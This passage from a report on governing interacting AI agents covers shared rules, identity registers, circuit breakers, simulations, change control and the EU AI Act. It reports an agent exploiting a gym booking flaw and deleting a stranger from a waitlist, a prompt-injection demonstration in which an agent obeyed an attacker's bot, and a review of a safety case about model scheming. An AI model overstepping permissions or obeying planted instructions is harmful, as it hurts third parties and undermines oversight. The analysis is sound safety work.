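A company whose AI system connects to another company's can change only its own end of the link. Suppose a shop's agent claims compensation for lost parcels from a courier's agent. The shop can't inspect the courier's agent, so it doesn't know which model that agent uses or when its instructions change. Each company's log covers only its own half of the exchange. If the shop's agent accepts $30 in full settlement of a $200 claim, the shop can't undo the deal unless the courier agrees.

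### The stranger on the waiting list

In August 2026, an AI agent removed a stranger from an Australian gym's waiting list. The case involved a link between systems run by different organisations, and the person harmed operated neither system. The agent's user, Andrew, had earlier asked it to book a class. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agent found a flaw in the booking system and reserved classes months beyond the normal limit.

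The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* says that the software checked permission when someone booked a class or joined a waiting list, but not when someone cancelled another person's place. This probably explains why the agent could remove the stranger but not put them back. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reports that the agent cited the system's permission checks when Andrew asked it to undo the removal. The stranger could rejoin only at the back of the list, and nobody appears to have told them what had happened.

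The stranger hadn't chosen to deal with an AI agent, had no agreement with Andrew or the company that made the agent, and had no way to prevent the harm. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) advised people to approve and monitor what their agents do, particularly when other users might be affected, and advised online services to check who is using them. An identity check wouldn't have been enough here if, as seems likely, the agent was using Andrew's own account. The service also had to check whether Andrew was allowed to cancel that particular place.

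### Three tiers of control

In their report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute sort systems of agents into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that any two interacting agents share.

| Tier | Example | Who can act | Basis for trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | The shop's own message, parcel and refund agents | The shop, throughout the system | The shop chose and configured the agents |
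| Several organisations accept shared rules | The shop's and courier's agents on a marketplace both have joined | Each company controls its own agents; the marketplace controls the rules and the channel | The marketplace checks members and can penalise them |
| Open environment with no common authority | The shop's agent and any agent that contacts it over the internet | Each company controls its own agents; voluntary groups can build shared standards | None, unless the shop can verify a claim |

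A company can be in a more open tier than it realises. If one of the shop's customers sends an AI agent to ask for a refund, the shop is dealing with an agent it doesn't govern, even if it designed its service for people. An attacker can also move an agent out of its intended tier. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, in which planted instructions led an agent to open a new chat connection and follow commands from the attacker's bot.

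In an open environment, a company's most dependable option is to give its agent a narrow job and treat everything it receives as untrusted. The company could instead let a more capable agent deal with others that follow the same voluntary standards, but the infrastructure for checking compliance is still immature. Agents in open environments already face attacks. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers counted 506 attempts to plant malicious instructions in 72 hours.

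### Knowing who is responsible for an agent

Even if the shop can't inspect the courier's agent, it can find out who is responsible for it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each agent have a permanent identifier in a central register, tied to the verified legal identity of its owner. The agent would sign its messages with a secret key, so anyone could check that a message came from someone holding that key. If an agent created another agent, the same owner would be responsible for both.

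If agents aren't linked to an owner, one party can pose as many, which security researchers call a *Sybil attack*. Moltbook had more than 1.5 million agents, but researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. On a marketplace that ranked couriers by the number of favourable reviews, a dishonest owner could have dozens of agents recommend one another.

Payment companies have already built part of this system. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent made a purchase on the cardholder's behalf. Reid and colleagues found no equivalent for agents in general. No widely trusted organisation issues identities to them, and there is no reliable way to tell everyone that an identity has been cancelled. Issuers can make credentials expire quickly, but short expiry times are awkward for agents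 that run for months.

Signed identities also help companies reconstruct what happened. If the shop and the courier sign their own records and use the same number for each claim, an investigator can match the records. A signature shows that the courier vouched for its record and stops the courier from secretly changing it afterwards, but it doesn't prove that the record is true.

### Shared definitions and agreements

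Companies can verify each other's agents and still misunderstand their messages. The courier might call a parcel "lost" when nobody has scanned it for ten days, while the shop might use the word for any parcel a customer says hasn't arrived. Both agents could fill in the same form correctly and still disagree about what they had settled. Reid and colleagues recommend that the parties define such words in their agreement and that the shared channel reject messages in the wrong format. Both agents should also state the terms of a deal before it becomes binding, so that people or software can notice a mismatch.

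The participation agreement can also set standards of conduct, require companies to report incidents and test their agents together, and name someone to settle disputes. Joint tests are valuable because no company can build an accurate copy of another's agent. The companies could, for example, deliberately compromise one agent in a test environment and see whether its instructions spread to the other agents.

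The agreement also needs to settle who pays for harm. When several agents contribute to a loss, it may be hard to tell which one caused it. Tomašev and colleagues point to company law, which can hold a firm liable as a whole without singling out an employee. They would also require an agent to post a bond before it takes on high-risk work. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the money would go to the injured party or an insurance pool. The overseer would need protection from manipulation. Insurers could also discourage the use of risky agents by charging more to cover them or refusing to do so.

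An agreement normally binds only the parties that accept it. Even if the gym's booking company had made an agreement with the makers of AI agents, the stranger would have needed a right to claim under it. The rules would have to let outsiders report harm and receive compensation, even if they had never heard of the agreement.

### Delays, limits and monitoring

In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on computer hardware, then lowers the limit to $10,000 after realising its mistake. The agent, which checked its authority only once, before negotiations began, agrees to a purchase above the new limit. The company then has to use the marketplace's dispute process. Its software should have checked the limit again, but a cooling-off period before the deal became final would have given the company another chance to stop the purchase. Such a delay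 is more practical when buying hardware than when booking a hotel's last room, and it helps only if somebody reviews the deal in time.

Limits on activity protect resources that many agents share, such as the capacity of a booking service. Reid and colleagues cite simulations in which language-model agents managed shared fisheries and pastures. In most rounds the agents used up the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. A company that restrains its own agents may leave more for its competitors, so the operator of the shared service has to enforce the limits on everyone.

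Other problems can be detected only by someone who can see all the agents. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that profit margins rose by about 36% in markets with two or three competitors after stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no explicit way to communicate, but each could learn from its rivals' prices that undercutting them was unprofitable. A marketplace can look for prices that rise together, but it should investigate before treating them as collusion, because sellers may also raise prices together when their costs go up.

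Agents can also destabilise a market without meaning to collude. Suppose thousands of people use agents to find the cheapest electricity supplier. One supplier cuts its price slightly, and all the agents switch to it at once. The supplier raises its price in response to the sudden demand, so the agents all move to the next supplier, which then raises its price too. Each agent is following its user's instructions, but no supplier can plan for the number of customers it will have the next day.

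### Circuit breakers

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that automatically pauses or slows activity when a measured quantity passes a threshold. US stock markets introduced circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. The table compares the current US rule with an invented version for the electricity market.

| Stage | US stock market | Electricity market with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close | 5% of all customers ask to switch within an hour |
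| Pause | Share trading stops for 15 minutes | New requests wait in a queue |
| Restart | Exchanges collect orders and use an auction to set opening prices | Staff identify the cause, then release the requests gradually |

A 13% fall in the index stops share trading for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends it for the day.

A pause in trading can give buyers time to return. During the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, which temporarily erased roughly $1 trillion from US share values, trading in a major futures contract paused automatically for five seconds, and the contract's price soon began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling because the pause didn't apply to them.

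A trading halt can also speed up the fall it is meant to stop, because traders who expect one may sell early to avoid being trapped. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On 7 January, prices reached the first threshold within 15 minutes of the market opening. When trading resumed, traders had a strong reason to sell quickly because the second threshold was only two percentage points away. Prices reached it almost immediately, and regulators suspended the rule that day.

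The American evidence is mixed. Goldstein and Kavajecz found signs that traders sped up their trades before the New York Stock Exchange's halt of October 1997. In March 2020, the 7% rule stopped trading on four days, and the fall did not reach 13% on any of them. A securities industry working group concluded that the halts had calmed the market, but the group included exchanges that ran the system, and nobody can know how prices would have moved without the halts.

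Reid et al. and Tomašev et al. both recommend keeping the triggers for AI agents secret, because an agent that knows a threshold can stay just below it. Secrecy might also weaken the magnet effect, at least until agents learn the thresholds from earlier halts. But stock exchanges publish their thresholds, which lets traders plan and check that the exchange treats everyone alike. A marketplace with secret triggers would need an independent auditor to check that the marketplace wasn't using them against competitors.

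Tomašev and colleagues would start with milder measures, such as higher fees or slower service for the agents involved, and pause all non-essential activity only if those failed. Normal activity would resume once someone had identified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. In an open environment, agents could continue on another platform, as trading in individual shares did in 2010. No organisation has the authority to stop them everywhere, and Reid and colleagues note that an operator that tried would have unclear legal protection.

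### A governed market for agents

Tomašev and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, combine most of these controls in a proposal for whole markets of AI agents. They worry that many limited agents could together do things that none of them could do alone, and might eventually match human abilities across the board without anyone having built such a system. Their response has four layers:

- The market's own rules would cover identity, fees, bonds, access and circuit breakers.
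- Every agent would have to meet minimum standards before joining, such as resistance to attack and a reliable way to stop it.
- Software and independent human overseers would monitor the market as a whole.
- Liability law, insurance and international standards would apply from outside.

The market would be closed off from the open internet and the ordinary financial system, with controlled gates between them. Agents might need a person's approval before an action could affect the outside world. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the market's value, because it exists to get things done outside, and that people couldn't review every action at high volumes.

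Tomašev and colleagues would also charge agents for the harm they cause others. Suppose agents share a database and one fills it with near-copies of existing entries, making every search slower and less accurate. The market could charge a high fee for an entry that is 95% redundant and a low one for new, verifiable information. Safety checks raise an agent's costs, so careless agents might otherwise undercut careful ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that buyers will pay more for agents with safety certificates.

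The proposal is for a future network, and many of its parts don't exist yet. Its layers could also fail together if the certifiers, the overseers and the judges of bonds all relied on similar models.

### What the SWARM simulations found

*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) tested several such rules in a simulation called SWARM. Each main scenario had five to ten agents following fixed scripts. Honest agents tried to do good work, opportunistic ones looked for quick gains, deceptive ones made bad work look good, and adversarial ones tried to cause harm.

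The program estimates the probability *p* that each interaction is beneficial, using signs such as progress on the task and the amount of work that has to be redone. It then calculates two measures:

- *Toxicity* is the average of 1 − *p* over the interactions that agents accept, so a toxicity of 0.3 means an estimated 30% chance of harm.
- *Welfare* is the total payoff to the agents, after any taxes and penalties.

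In the best-known result, welfare was 40.2% lower under strict rules, at 108.50 instead of 181.38, and toxicity stayed at 0.300. The strict scenario had a transaction tax, random audits and a circuit breaker that froze agents with high toxicity. But compared with the unregulated scenario, it also had one more opportunistic agent, an added adversarial agent and different payoffs. The rules may therefore have prevented some harm that the comparison can't show.

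A fairer test changed only the circuit breaker's threshold within the strict scenario.

| An agent is frozen when its toxicity exceeds | Average toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 | 109 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 144 |
| 0.65 | 0.327 | 147 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.65 to 0.35 reduced toxicity by about 8% and welfare by 26%. Lowering it further to 0.20 removed most of the remaining welfare and increased toxicity. In another scenario, agents written to stay just within the limit produced the highest welfare, 354.80, but also a toxicity of 0.353.

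A separate experiment charged agents for the harm they caused others. As the charge rose from nothing to its maximum, welfare fell from +262 to −67, while toxicity stayed at 0.315. This looks like a disaster, but much of it comes from how the simulation counts harm. Take an interaction with a 70% chance of being beneficial. If success is worth 2 to the two agents, failure costs them 1, and failure also does 2 units of harm to others, then

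expected gain to the agents = 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1,

expected harm to others = 0.3 × 2 = 0.6.

With no charge, the agents keep 1.1 and welfare doesn't include the harm to others. At the maximum charge, each agent pays for the full harm, so the formula counts it twice. Together the agents pay 1.2 and end up with −0.1. When each agent paid for half the harm, so that it was counted once, welfare in the full simulation was +97. The starting figure of +262 therefore leaves out the losses of people like the stranger on the gym's list, and the final figure of −67 overstates them.

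The scripted agents couldn't respond to the charge, so toxicity didn't change. In a companion experiment, Aiersilan and Savitt combined the charge with a changing standard for accepting interactions. Toxicity fell by 34%, and welfare was 137% higher than under a fixed standard. They also report that welfare recovered substantially when agents could learn to improve their work after a rejection. A charge is therefore more promising when agents, or the companies that run them, can change what they do.

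A simulation can show that a rule may backfire and help explain why, but it can't determine the right threshold for a real market, where agents adapt and harm is harder to measure. Aiersilan and Savitt did not calibrate *p* against people's judgements of which interactions were harmful. An operator could learn more by replaying its own records with several thresholds and counting how many harmful and legitimate transactions each would have stopped. This still wouldn't show how agents would react to the rule.

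### Privacy and the power of large platforms

A register that ties every agent to a legal owner could also become a record of what people buy, read and ask about. If one organisation ran it, a leak or a government demand could expose the whole record. The risk is more serious for someone whose agent looks up information about an illness than for two companies that trade, since the companies usually need to know each other's legal identity anyway.

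Cryptography can reduce the conflict. Reid and colleagues describe methods that let an agent prove a claim, such as having enough money for a purchase, without revealing the account balance. A register could similarly give the shop a code for each customer's agent and withhold the owner's name unless there was a dispute. People would still have to trust whoever held the names. Services could also limit identity checks to actions that affect others. For example, a gym could check identity when an agent cancels a place but not when it reads the timetable.

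The second objection is that shared rules favour large companies. If joining a marketplace costs $20,000 a year in tests, audits and insurance, a shop with 10,000 orders a year pays $2 an order, while a company with ten million pays a fifth of a cent. Incompatible identity systems could also tie smaller firms to one supplier. Tomašev and colleagues want disclosure rules to take account of a company's size, and they warn that powerful interests could capture the central infrastructure. A platform that also sells its own goods would have a reason to set fees and circuit breakers in its own favour.

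This is a good argument for open standards and for separating the people who enforce the rules from those who trade under them. It is a weaker argument against shared rules, because a small shop has little power to investigate a dishonest agent or negotiate with a large courier by itself. Not every problem between organisations needs a shared system. For example, the gym's booking company could have protected the stranger with one more permission check in its own software.

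## Responsibility, change control and testing inside the deploying organisation

A missing permission check is easy to add, but it has to be someone's job to look for it. Staff also have to maintain every control on a link, adjust it when the system around it changes and test it together with the other parts. Otherwise, a control that worked at first may no longer protect anything a year later.

### An owner for every link

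The double refund began on a link between two teams. The shop's programmers looked after the harness and its accounts staff looked after the money, so each could assume the other was watching the payment company's replies. The shop can prevent this by naming one person as the owner of each link, with a deputy for nights and holidays. The owner should know what passes over the link, how much harm its worst plausible failure would do, which controls protect it and how to shut it off.

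Owners also need information from suppliers. The payment company can tell the shop how long its replies may take and whether it rejects repeated instructions. The model's provider can describe known weaknesses and promise notice before it changes or withdraws a version. A small shop may not get all these answers, and where one is missing, the owner should design for the worse possibility.

The person who asks for a change shouldn't also approve it. If the head of customer service wants to raise the agent's refund limit from $50 to $500 to shorten queues, the owner of the payment link should decide. Separating the two roles achieves little if both people report to a manager whose bonus depends on short queues.

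Owners need authority to halt work. Kroll and colleagues argue that permission to object is enough only if leaders have agreed beforehand to act on objections. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly against launching at temperatures below what the rockets were designed for. The launch went ahead because of pressure at NASA and its contractor.

Large internet companies use a more binding arrangement called an *error budget*. Managers agree in advance how much a service may fail, and they delay new features if it exceeds that limit. They can usually overrule the delay, but this is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. The shop could set an error budget for late refunds. A budget would be a poor way to handle leaked addresses, because it treats some failures as acceptable.

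### What Boeing changed, and who knew

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both crashes involved MCAS, flight-control software that Boeing had added because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. MCAS was not AI, but official investigators have documented unusually well how knowledge of a change to it got lost.

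MCAS lowered the nose when a sensor showed that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and gave it more power to lower the nose. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing reassessed the danger, with pilots trying the stronger version in a simulator, and still rated a false activation "major", the second lowest of four levels.

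The simulator tests reproduced the movement that MCAS would cause but not the sensor fault behind it. In a real aircraft, that fault also made the control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The accident crews had to work out what was wrong amid these alerts, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed. Fortune (2020) reported that in 2012, before the accidents, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation. Boeing had assumed pilots would respond in four seconds, according to The Columbian, or three, according to Indonesian investigators cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

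The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had to approve the design. The US transport department's inspector general later traced who had heard about the stronger MCAS, as Courthouse News (2020) and the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020) reported. The FAA asked a team from NASA and ten aviation authorities, including the FAA itself, to examine the approval. That team's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), is the source for the third row of this table.

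| Group | What it knew |
|---|---|
| FAA flight-test staff | Boeing had changed MCAS |
| FAA certification engineers | Key engineers did not know of the change, and Boeing sent the FAA no documents describing it |
| FAA board that assessed pilot training | Too little about MCAS to judge what training pilots needed, because the draft crew manual no longer mentioned it |
| Airline pilots | Nothing from their manuals or training, which left MCAS out |

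The Columbian, citing a later audit, reported that Boeing mentioned the change in briefings to some FAA staff but played it down. The information did not reach everyone at the FAA whose decisions depended on it.

The FAA allows some Boeing employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. In late 2013 it had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by March 2017 all 91. The Joint Authorities Technical Review considers delegation normal and not unsafe in itself, but it found signs of undue pressure on the employees who gave approvals. The FAA also knew too little about MCAS to check their work independently.

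The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2021) found that both organisations had followed the approval process. For a changed aircraft, that process required engineers to examine the changed parts and whatever those parts affected, but not to analyse all the interactions in the aircraft. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, written by Democratic staff, called two crashes of an aircraft that complied with the rules clear evidence that the rules were flawed. It also blamed Boeing's management for a lack of openness, so a better process alone would probably not have been enough.

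Kroll and colleagues point out that Boeing told regulators a similar system already worked well in a military tanker, although the version in the MAX differed in important ways. AI companies could easily repeat this argument. The shop would make the same mistake if it raised the refund limit to $500 because the agent had a good record with refunds under $50. People who ask for $400 may include more fraudsters, and the clerk who quickly reviews refunds each evening may not know that some are now large.

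### Near misses

The Indonesian aircraft had almost the same problem on its previous flight, with a different crew. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised what was happening, and the captain switched off the electric motor that was moving the nose. The crew flew on by hand. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the conflicting airspeed and altitude readings and a warning light. The NTSB's account doesn't mention him reporting the repeated nose-down movements. The aircraft took off again the next morning and crashed.

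A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. The shop has one whenever the gate blocks a second payment or the clerk happens to spot a wrong name. A useful report records which link was involved, what prevented the harm and what would have happened otherwise. If luck prevented the harm, the link needs another control. Somebody has to read the reports together. A programmer who sees one blocked payment may treat it as proof that the gate works, but forty in a week suggest that the harness has a fault.

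People report more problems when they don't expect punishment. Aviation and medicine have protected reporting schemes for this reason, and Kroll and colleagues suggest that AI needs something similar. A rise in reports may mean that the system has become more dangerous or that staff have become more willing to speak. The shop can tell which by comparing reports with events its software counts automatically, such as blocked payments.

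### Changes that undo earlier evidence

*Change control* is a procedure for reviewing changes before they take effect and reversing them if they go wrong. In a deployed AI system, it has to cover much more than code, because changing one part can invalidate evidence about parts that stayed the same.

| Change | What the shop can no longer assume |
|---|---|
| A new model version | That the gate still catches the same share of errors, since the new model may make different ones |
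| A web browser for the agent | That customers' data has no route out of the shop |
| A refund limit of $500 instead of $50 | That a day's undetected errors will cost no more than before |
| One reviewer instead of two | That reviewers will see urgent requests in time |
| A reworded instruction to the model | That earlier test results still apply |

The last row is included because Reid and colleagues list sensitivity to small changes of wording among the ways language models are unreliable. Staffing changes are easy to overlook because they don't involve any change to the software. If two reviewers are each busy 45% of the time and one leaves, the other will be busy 90% of the time, and by the formula for reviewers' queues the average wait will rise from about 37 seconds to nearly seven minutes.

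The deploying organisation can decide in advance which changes qualify for a shorter review. A corrected spelling in a customer email needs only a quick check. A security repair may have to go out the same day, so the organisation can review urgent changes like this one after release.

### Replacing a model, step by step

Suppose the shop has grown to 10,000 tasks a day and wants to replace the model behind its refund agent.

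1. The programmer who wants the new model writes down every known difference, including its speed, the instructions it needs and the format of its tool calls.
2. The owner of each link reviews the impact by checking which rules and test results depended on the old model. If the new one works twice as fast, for example, the clerk may have twice as many refunds to compare each evening.
3. Engineers test the whole system in staging and add a test for every near miss since the last change.
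4. The harness gives the new model copies of real conversations but discards its tool calls, an arrangement known as *shadow running*. Staff look hardest at refunds that only the new model would have paid.
5. Someone who didn't request the change approves a limited release and writes down what will end it, such as one duplicate payment or an average approval wait of more than five minutes.
6. The new model handles 5% of tasks, with refunds of up to $50. Each customer stays with one model throughout a case.
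7. If a stop condition occurs, the harness automatically sends new cases to the old model. Staff then finish any half-completed cases and check the notes the new model left in customers' records, because the old model will read them.
8. If no stop condition occurs, the shop raises the share in stages. It tells everyone who relied on the old arrangement, including the clerk, and keeps the old version ready until the new one has handled a full month.

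Shadow running can't show how customers would have replied to the new model, so the limited release has to last long enough to reveal the faults that shadow running missed. If the new model handles 5% of 10,000 daily tasks, it handles 500 a day. A fault that affects one task in 1,000 will appear about once every two days, so a limited release lasting one afternoon would probably miss it.

Rollback restores the earlier software, but it can't recall money or emails that have already been sent. Rollback may also be impossible if the provider has withdrawn the old model, so the shop should confirm the withdrawal date before starting.

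Two accidents described in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) show why it matters how large a release is and how quickly it can be stopped. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. That is about 1,500 orders a second, so the stop condition would have had to be automatic. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Sending the update to a few thousand machines first would probably have exposed the fault after crashing far fewer computers.

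### Breaking the system on purpose

Testing each part separately would not have revealed the double refund. Engineers need to assemble the system in staging, with a simulated payment company and courier, and then deliberately disrupt the links between the parts, a technique called *fault injection*.

| Injected fault | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The payment company replies after a minute | The harness asks about the first payment before sending another |
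| The same handoff arrives twice | The refund agent pays once |
| A handoff arrives without an order number | The refund agent stops and asks |
| The courier's feed lists delivered parcels as lost | The owner gets an alert about the unusual number of losses |
| A manager cancels a credential during a refund | The agent stops, and staff receive a list of unfinished payments |
| The approval queue is full | Agents wait, and no request goes through by default |

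The MCAS tests show that engineers should inject a fault at its source. For example, if they test a slow payment by slowing down the simulated payment company, customers may write again to ask where their money is, a second agent may open a new case for each message, and the supervisor's queue may fill up with duplicates. If they instead gave the harness a message that the payment had timed out, they would reproduce only the symptom they expected.

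Some internet companies also inject faults into their live systems, a practice called *chaos engineering*. This avoids the differences between staging and real use, but the faults can harm real customers. The shop could limit such tests to delays and to orders its own staff have placed.

Staff need practice as well. In one exercise, the manager could announce that the agent has begun paying wrongful refunds in staging, and time how long the people on duty take to notice the right alert, find the link's owner and stop the payments. If the live system pays 240 refunds an hour and stopping it takes 25 minutes, 100 refunds will go out before it stops. The shop should run the exercise at least once at a weekend, with the link's owner away. A *premortem* takes less work. The team imagines that a project has already failed and lists possible reasons, which gives people an acceptable way to voice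 doubts they might otherwise keep to themselves.

### What 300 clean runs can show

The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of agents. Ten agents have

10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45

possible pairs and 120 possible groups of three. Testing each pair 300 times would take 13,500 runs, before adding any tools or people. Removing links reduces the work. If nine agents communicate only with one orchestrator, there are nine direct links to test, though the agents can still affect one another through shared files.

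Suppose the shop runs the whole system 300 times and sees no failure. If *p* is the true failure rate and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01, or 1%.

A system that fails once in 100 tasks has about a one in twenty chance of completing 300 test runs without a failure, so 300 clean runs rule out a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives the approximate upper limit for other test sizes. If one of the 300 runs fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%. At 10,000 tasks a day, a 1% failure rate means 100 failures a day, and ruling out more than one a day would take about 30,000 clean runs.

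An organisation may be able to run 30,000 simulated tasks but not to check all the results by hand, which would take 2,500 hours at five minutes each. Software can check every result for duplicate payments, while people judge a sample for subtler faults such as misleading advice.

The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones. Three hundred repetitions of three invented complaints mostly test those three situations. Tasks copied from last month's customers are better, but they won't include new kinds of fraud or the rush before a holiday, and models may behave differently when they detect a test. Tests are good at finding common failures, but for rare ones the shop has to rely more on controls that limit the damage, such as the daily cap on refunds.

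### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The shop might write a short one about double refunds.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The system pays each refund at most once |
| Argument | The harness checks before it repeats an instruction, and the payment company rejects repeats; either would be enough |
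| Evidence | Fault tests with slow and missing replies, and the payment company's written confirmation |
| Limits | The current harness, and refunds through this payment company only |
| Review | Before either company changes its payment software, or after any duplicate payment |

The last two rows connect the safety case to change control, because they tell the link's owner when the argument needs another look.

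Google DeepMind published a much more ambitious safety case in 2025. It argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm inside the company by *scheming*, that is, covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and an understanding of its own situation, and its tests indicated that the model lacked these abilities.

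Barrett and colleagues, who were outside DeepMind, asked what system the argument was about. DeepMind had not published a description of the whole deployment, so the researchers drew their own, with 11 components. These included the harness, the memory, the software that gives access to tools, the monitors, and the people who assign and review work. DeepMind's tests covered only one component, the language model.

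The other ten matter because they could supply what the model lacks. A model can learn from its instructions and stored memories where it is running and who watches it, so it doesn't have to work this out. A harness can also link many steps that each look harmless to a monitor, which reduces the need for stealth. Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests gave moderate support to narrow claims about the model's performance on the test tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked these abilities in deployment.

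They also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. The disasters at Knight Capital and CrowdStrike needed only access to a powerful system and a failure of ordinary checks, and nobody at either company was hiding anything.

The published case did not define "severe harm" or explain whether "internal" use meant use within DeepMind or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. It was meant to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but it included no measurable event that would end it sooner. Barrett and colleagues considered this a serious gap because the argument relies on the model lacking certain abilities, and developers are deliberately improving some of them. They wanted the case to state which changes would require a new assessment.

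This criticism shows a gap in the argument but does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and could not inspect its internal controls. They were unsure whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision. They praised DeepMind for publishing the case, since outsiders could not have examined it otherwise.

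The review took six people about a day a week for three months. The shop can't spare that much time for a refund agent, but it could ask an engineer from another team to spend a day trying to prove the case wrong. The engineer should have real doubts and some influence over the decision. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which people told to play devil's advocate had little effect when others saw their dissent as a formality.

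### Pressure, paperwork and missing data

Commercial pressure first weakens the parts of these practices that cause delay. Before the Chernobyl disaster, operators postponed a planned safety test for many hours so that the reactor could keep supplying power to factories that had production quotas to meet. The delay contributed to a hazardous condition that the late shift did not recognise. A company waiting to launch a product may likewise shorten a trial or move it to a weekend, when different people are on duty. If it has to shorten the trial, it will have less evidence about the new model, so it can limit its exposure by releasing the model to fewer customers with a lower refund limit.

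People under pressure can also change the test itself. Kroll and colleagues describe how a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates could damage the bank. Its risk staff changed the model's assumptions in response, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after interest rates rose. A deployer can make such changes harder by setting the pass mark before anyone sees the results and recording who changes it.

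Many of the processes in this section produce documents, and a company can have all of these documents without anyone using them. Kroll and colleagues warn that large amounts of irrelevant or incorrect paperwork can be worse than none, because it hides risks and makes people feel safe. They also note that researchers have rarely tested whether documentation makes AI systems safer. A manager can get some idea of whether the register works by picking a link at random and asking its owner to shut it in staging within five minutes. If the listed owner has left the company, the register has failed, even if it looks complete.

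The shortage of incident data is harder to solve. A company with three near misses a year can't tell whether a new procedure has helped, and a year without accidents may just be luck. Companies could learn more by pooling their reports, but each has reason to hide its failures from customers and competitors. A shared scheme could remove company names and still record the model version, the tools, the control that failed and the number of tasks the system had handled, which is needed to calculate how often incidents occur.

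## What laws and official guidance require

Most organisations that name an owner for each link or test their whole system do so voluntarily, but some laws now require parts of this work. The broadest is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which sets separate duties for companies that develop models, companies that build systems, and organisations that use those systems. Its strictest rules apply to systems it classes as *high-risk*, such as software that sorts job applicants or emergency patients.

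### A hospital buys a triage system

Suppose a public hospital in the EU buys software that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The supplier built the software on another company's general-purpose language model.

| Organisation | Main duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Model company | Document the model and tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do (Article 53); for the most powerful models, also assess and reduce large-scale risks (Article 55) |
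| Triage supplier | Manage the system's risks, write instructions, and design the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14, among others) |
| Hospital | Follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs and report serious incidents (Article 26) |

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. The supplier can build safeguards into the software or specify measures for the hospital to carry out. Article 26 requires the hospital to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article limits a nurse's workload or requires anyone to measure how many wrong scores nurses catch. Given how often people in experiments approved dangerous requests, a hospital could formally comply and still have weak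 oversight.

Article 25 of the AI Act, as amended in July by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires the supplier and the model company to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier needs to meet its duties. Companies that provide tools or services for the triage system need the same kind of agreement with the supplier, except when the tools are free and open-source. The amendment added fines for breaking this rule.

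The hospital would be in a much worse position if it told a general office assistant to rank patients, because giving the assistant a high-risk purpose would make the hospital the provider of a high-risk system, with the duties that role carries. The assistant's original provider would normally have to hand over documentation, disclose known weaknesses and allow access for testing. It has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system, which gives providers a reason to include that prohibition in their terms.

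### The link that nobody clearly has to control

Suppose the hospital also uses AI software from a third company to assign beds. This software moves patients with low urgency scores to a quiet waiting area, where nurses measure blood pressure less often. The triage system recalculates each score from the latest readings. If a patient in the waiting area gets worse, the score stays low because nobody has taken a new reading, and the low score keeps the patient there, even though both systems are working as designed.

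Each organisation has a duty that comes close to this problem:

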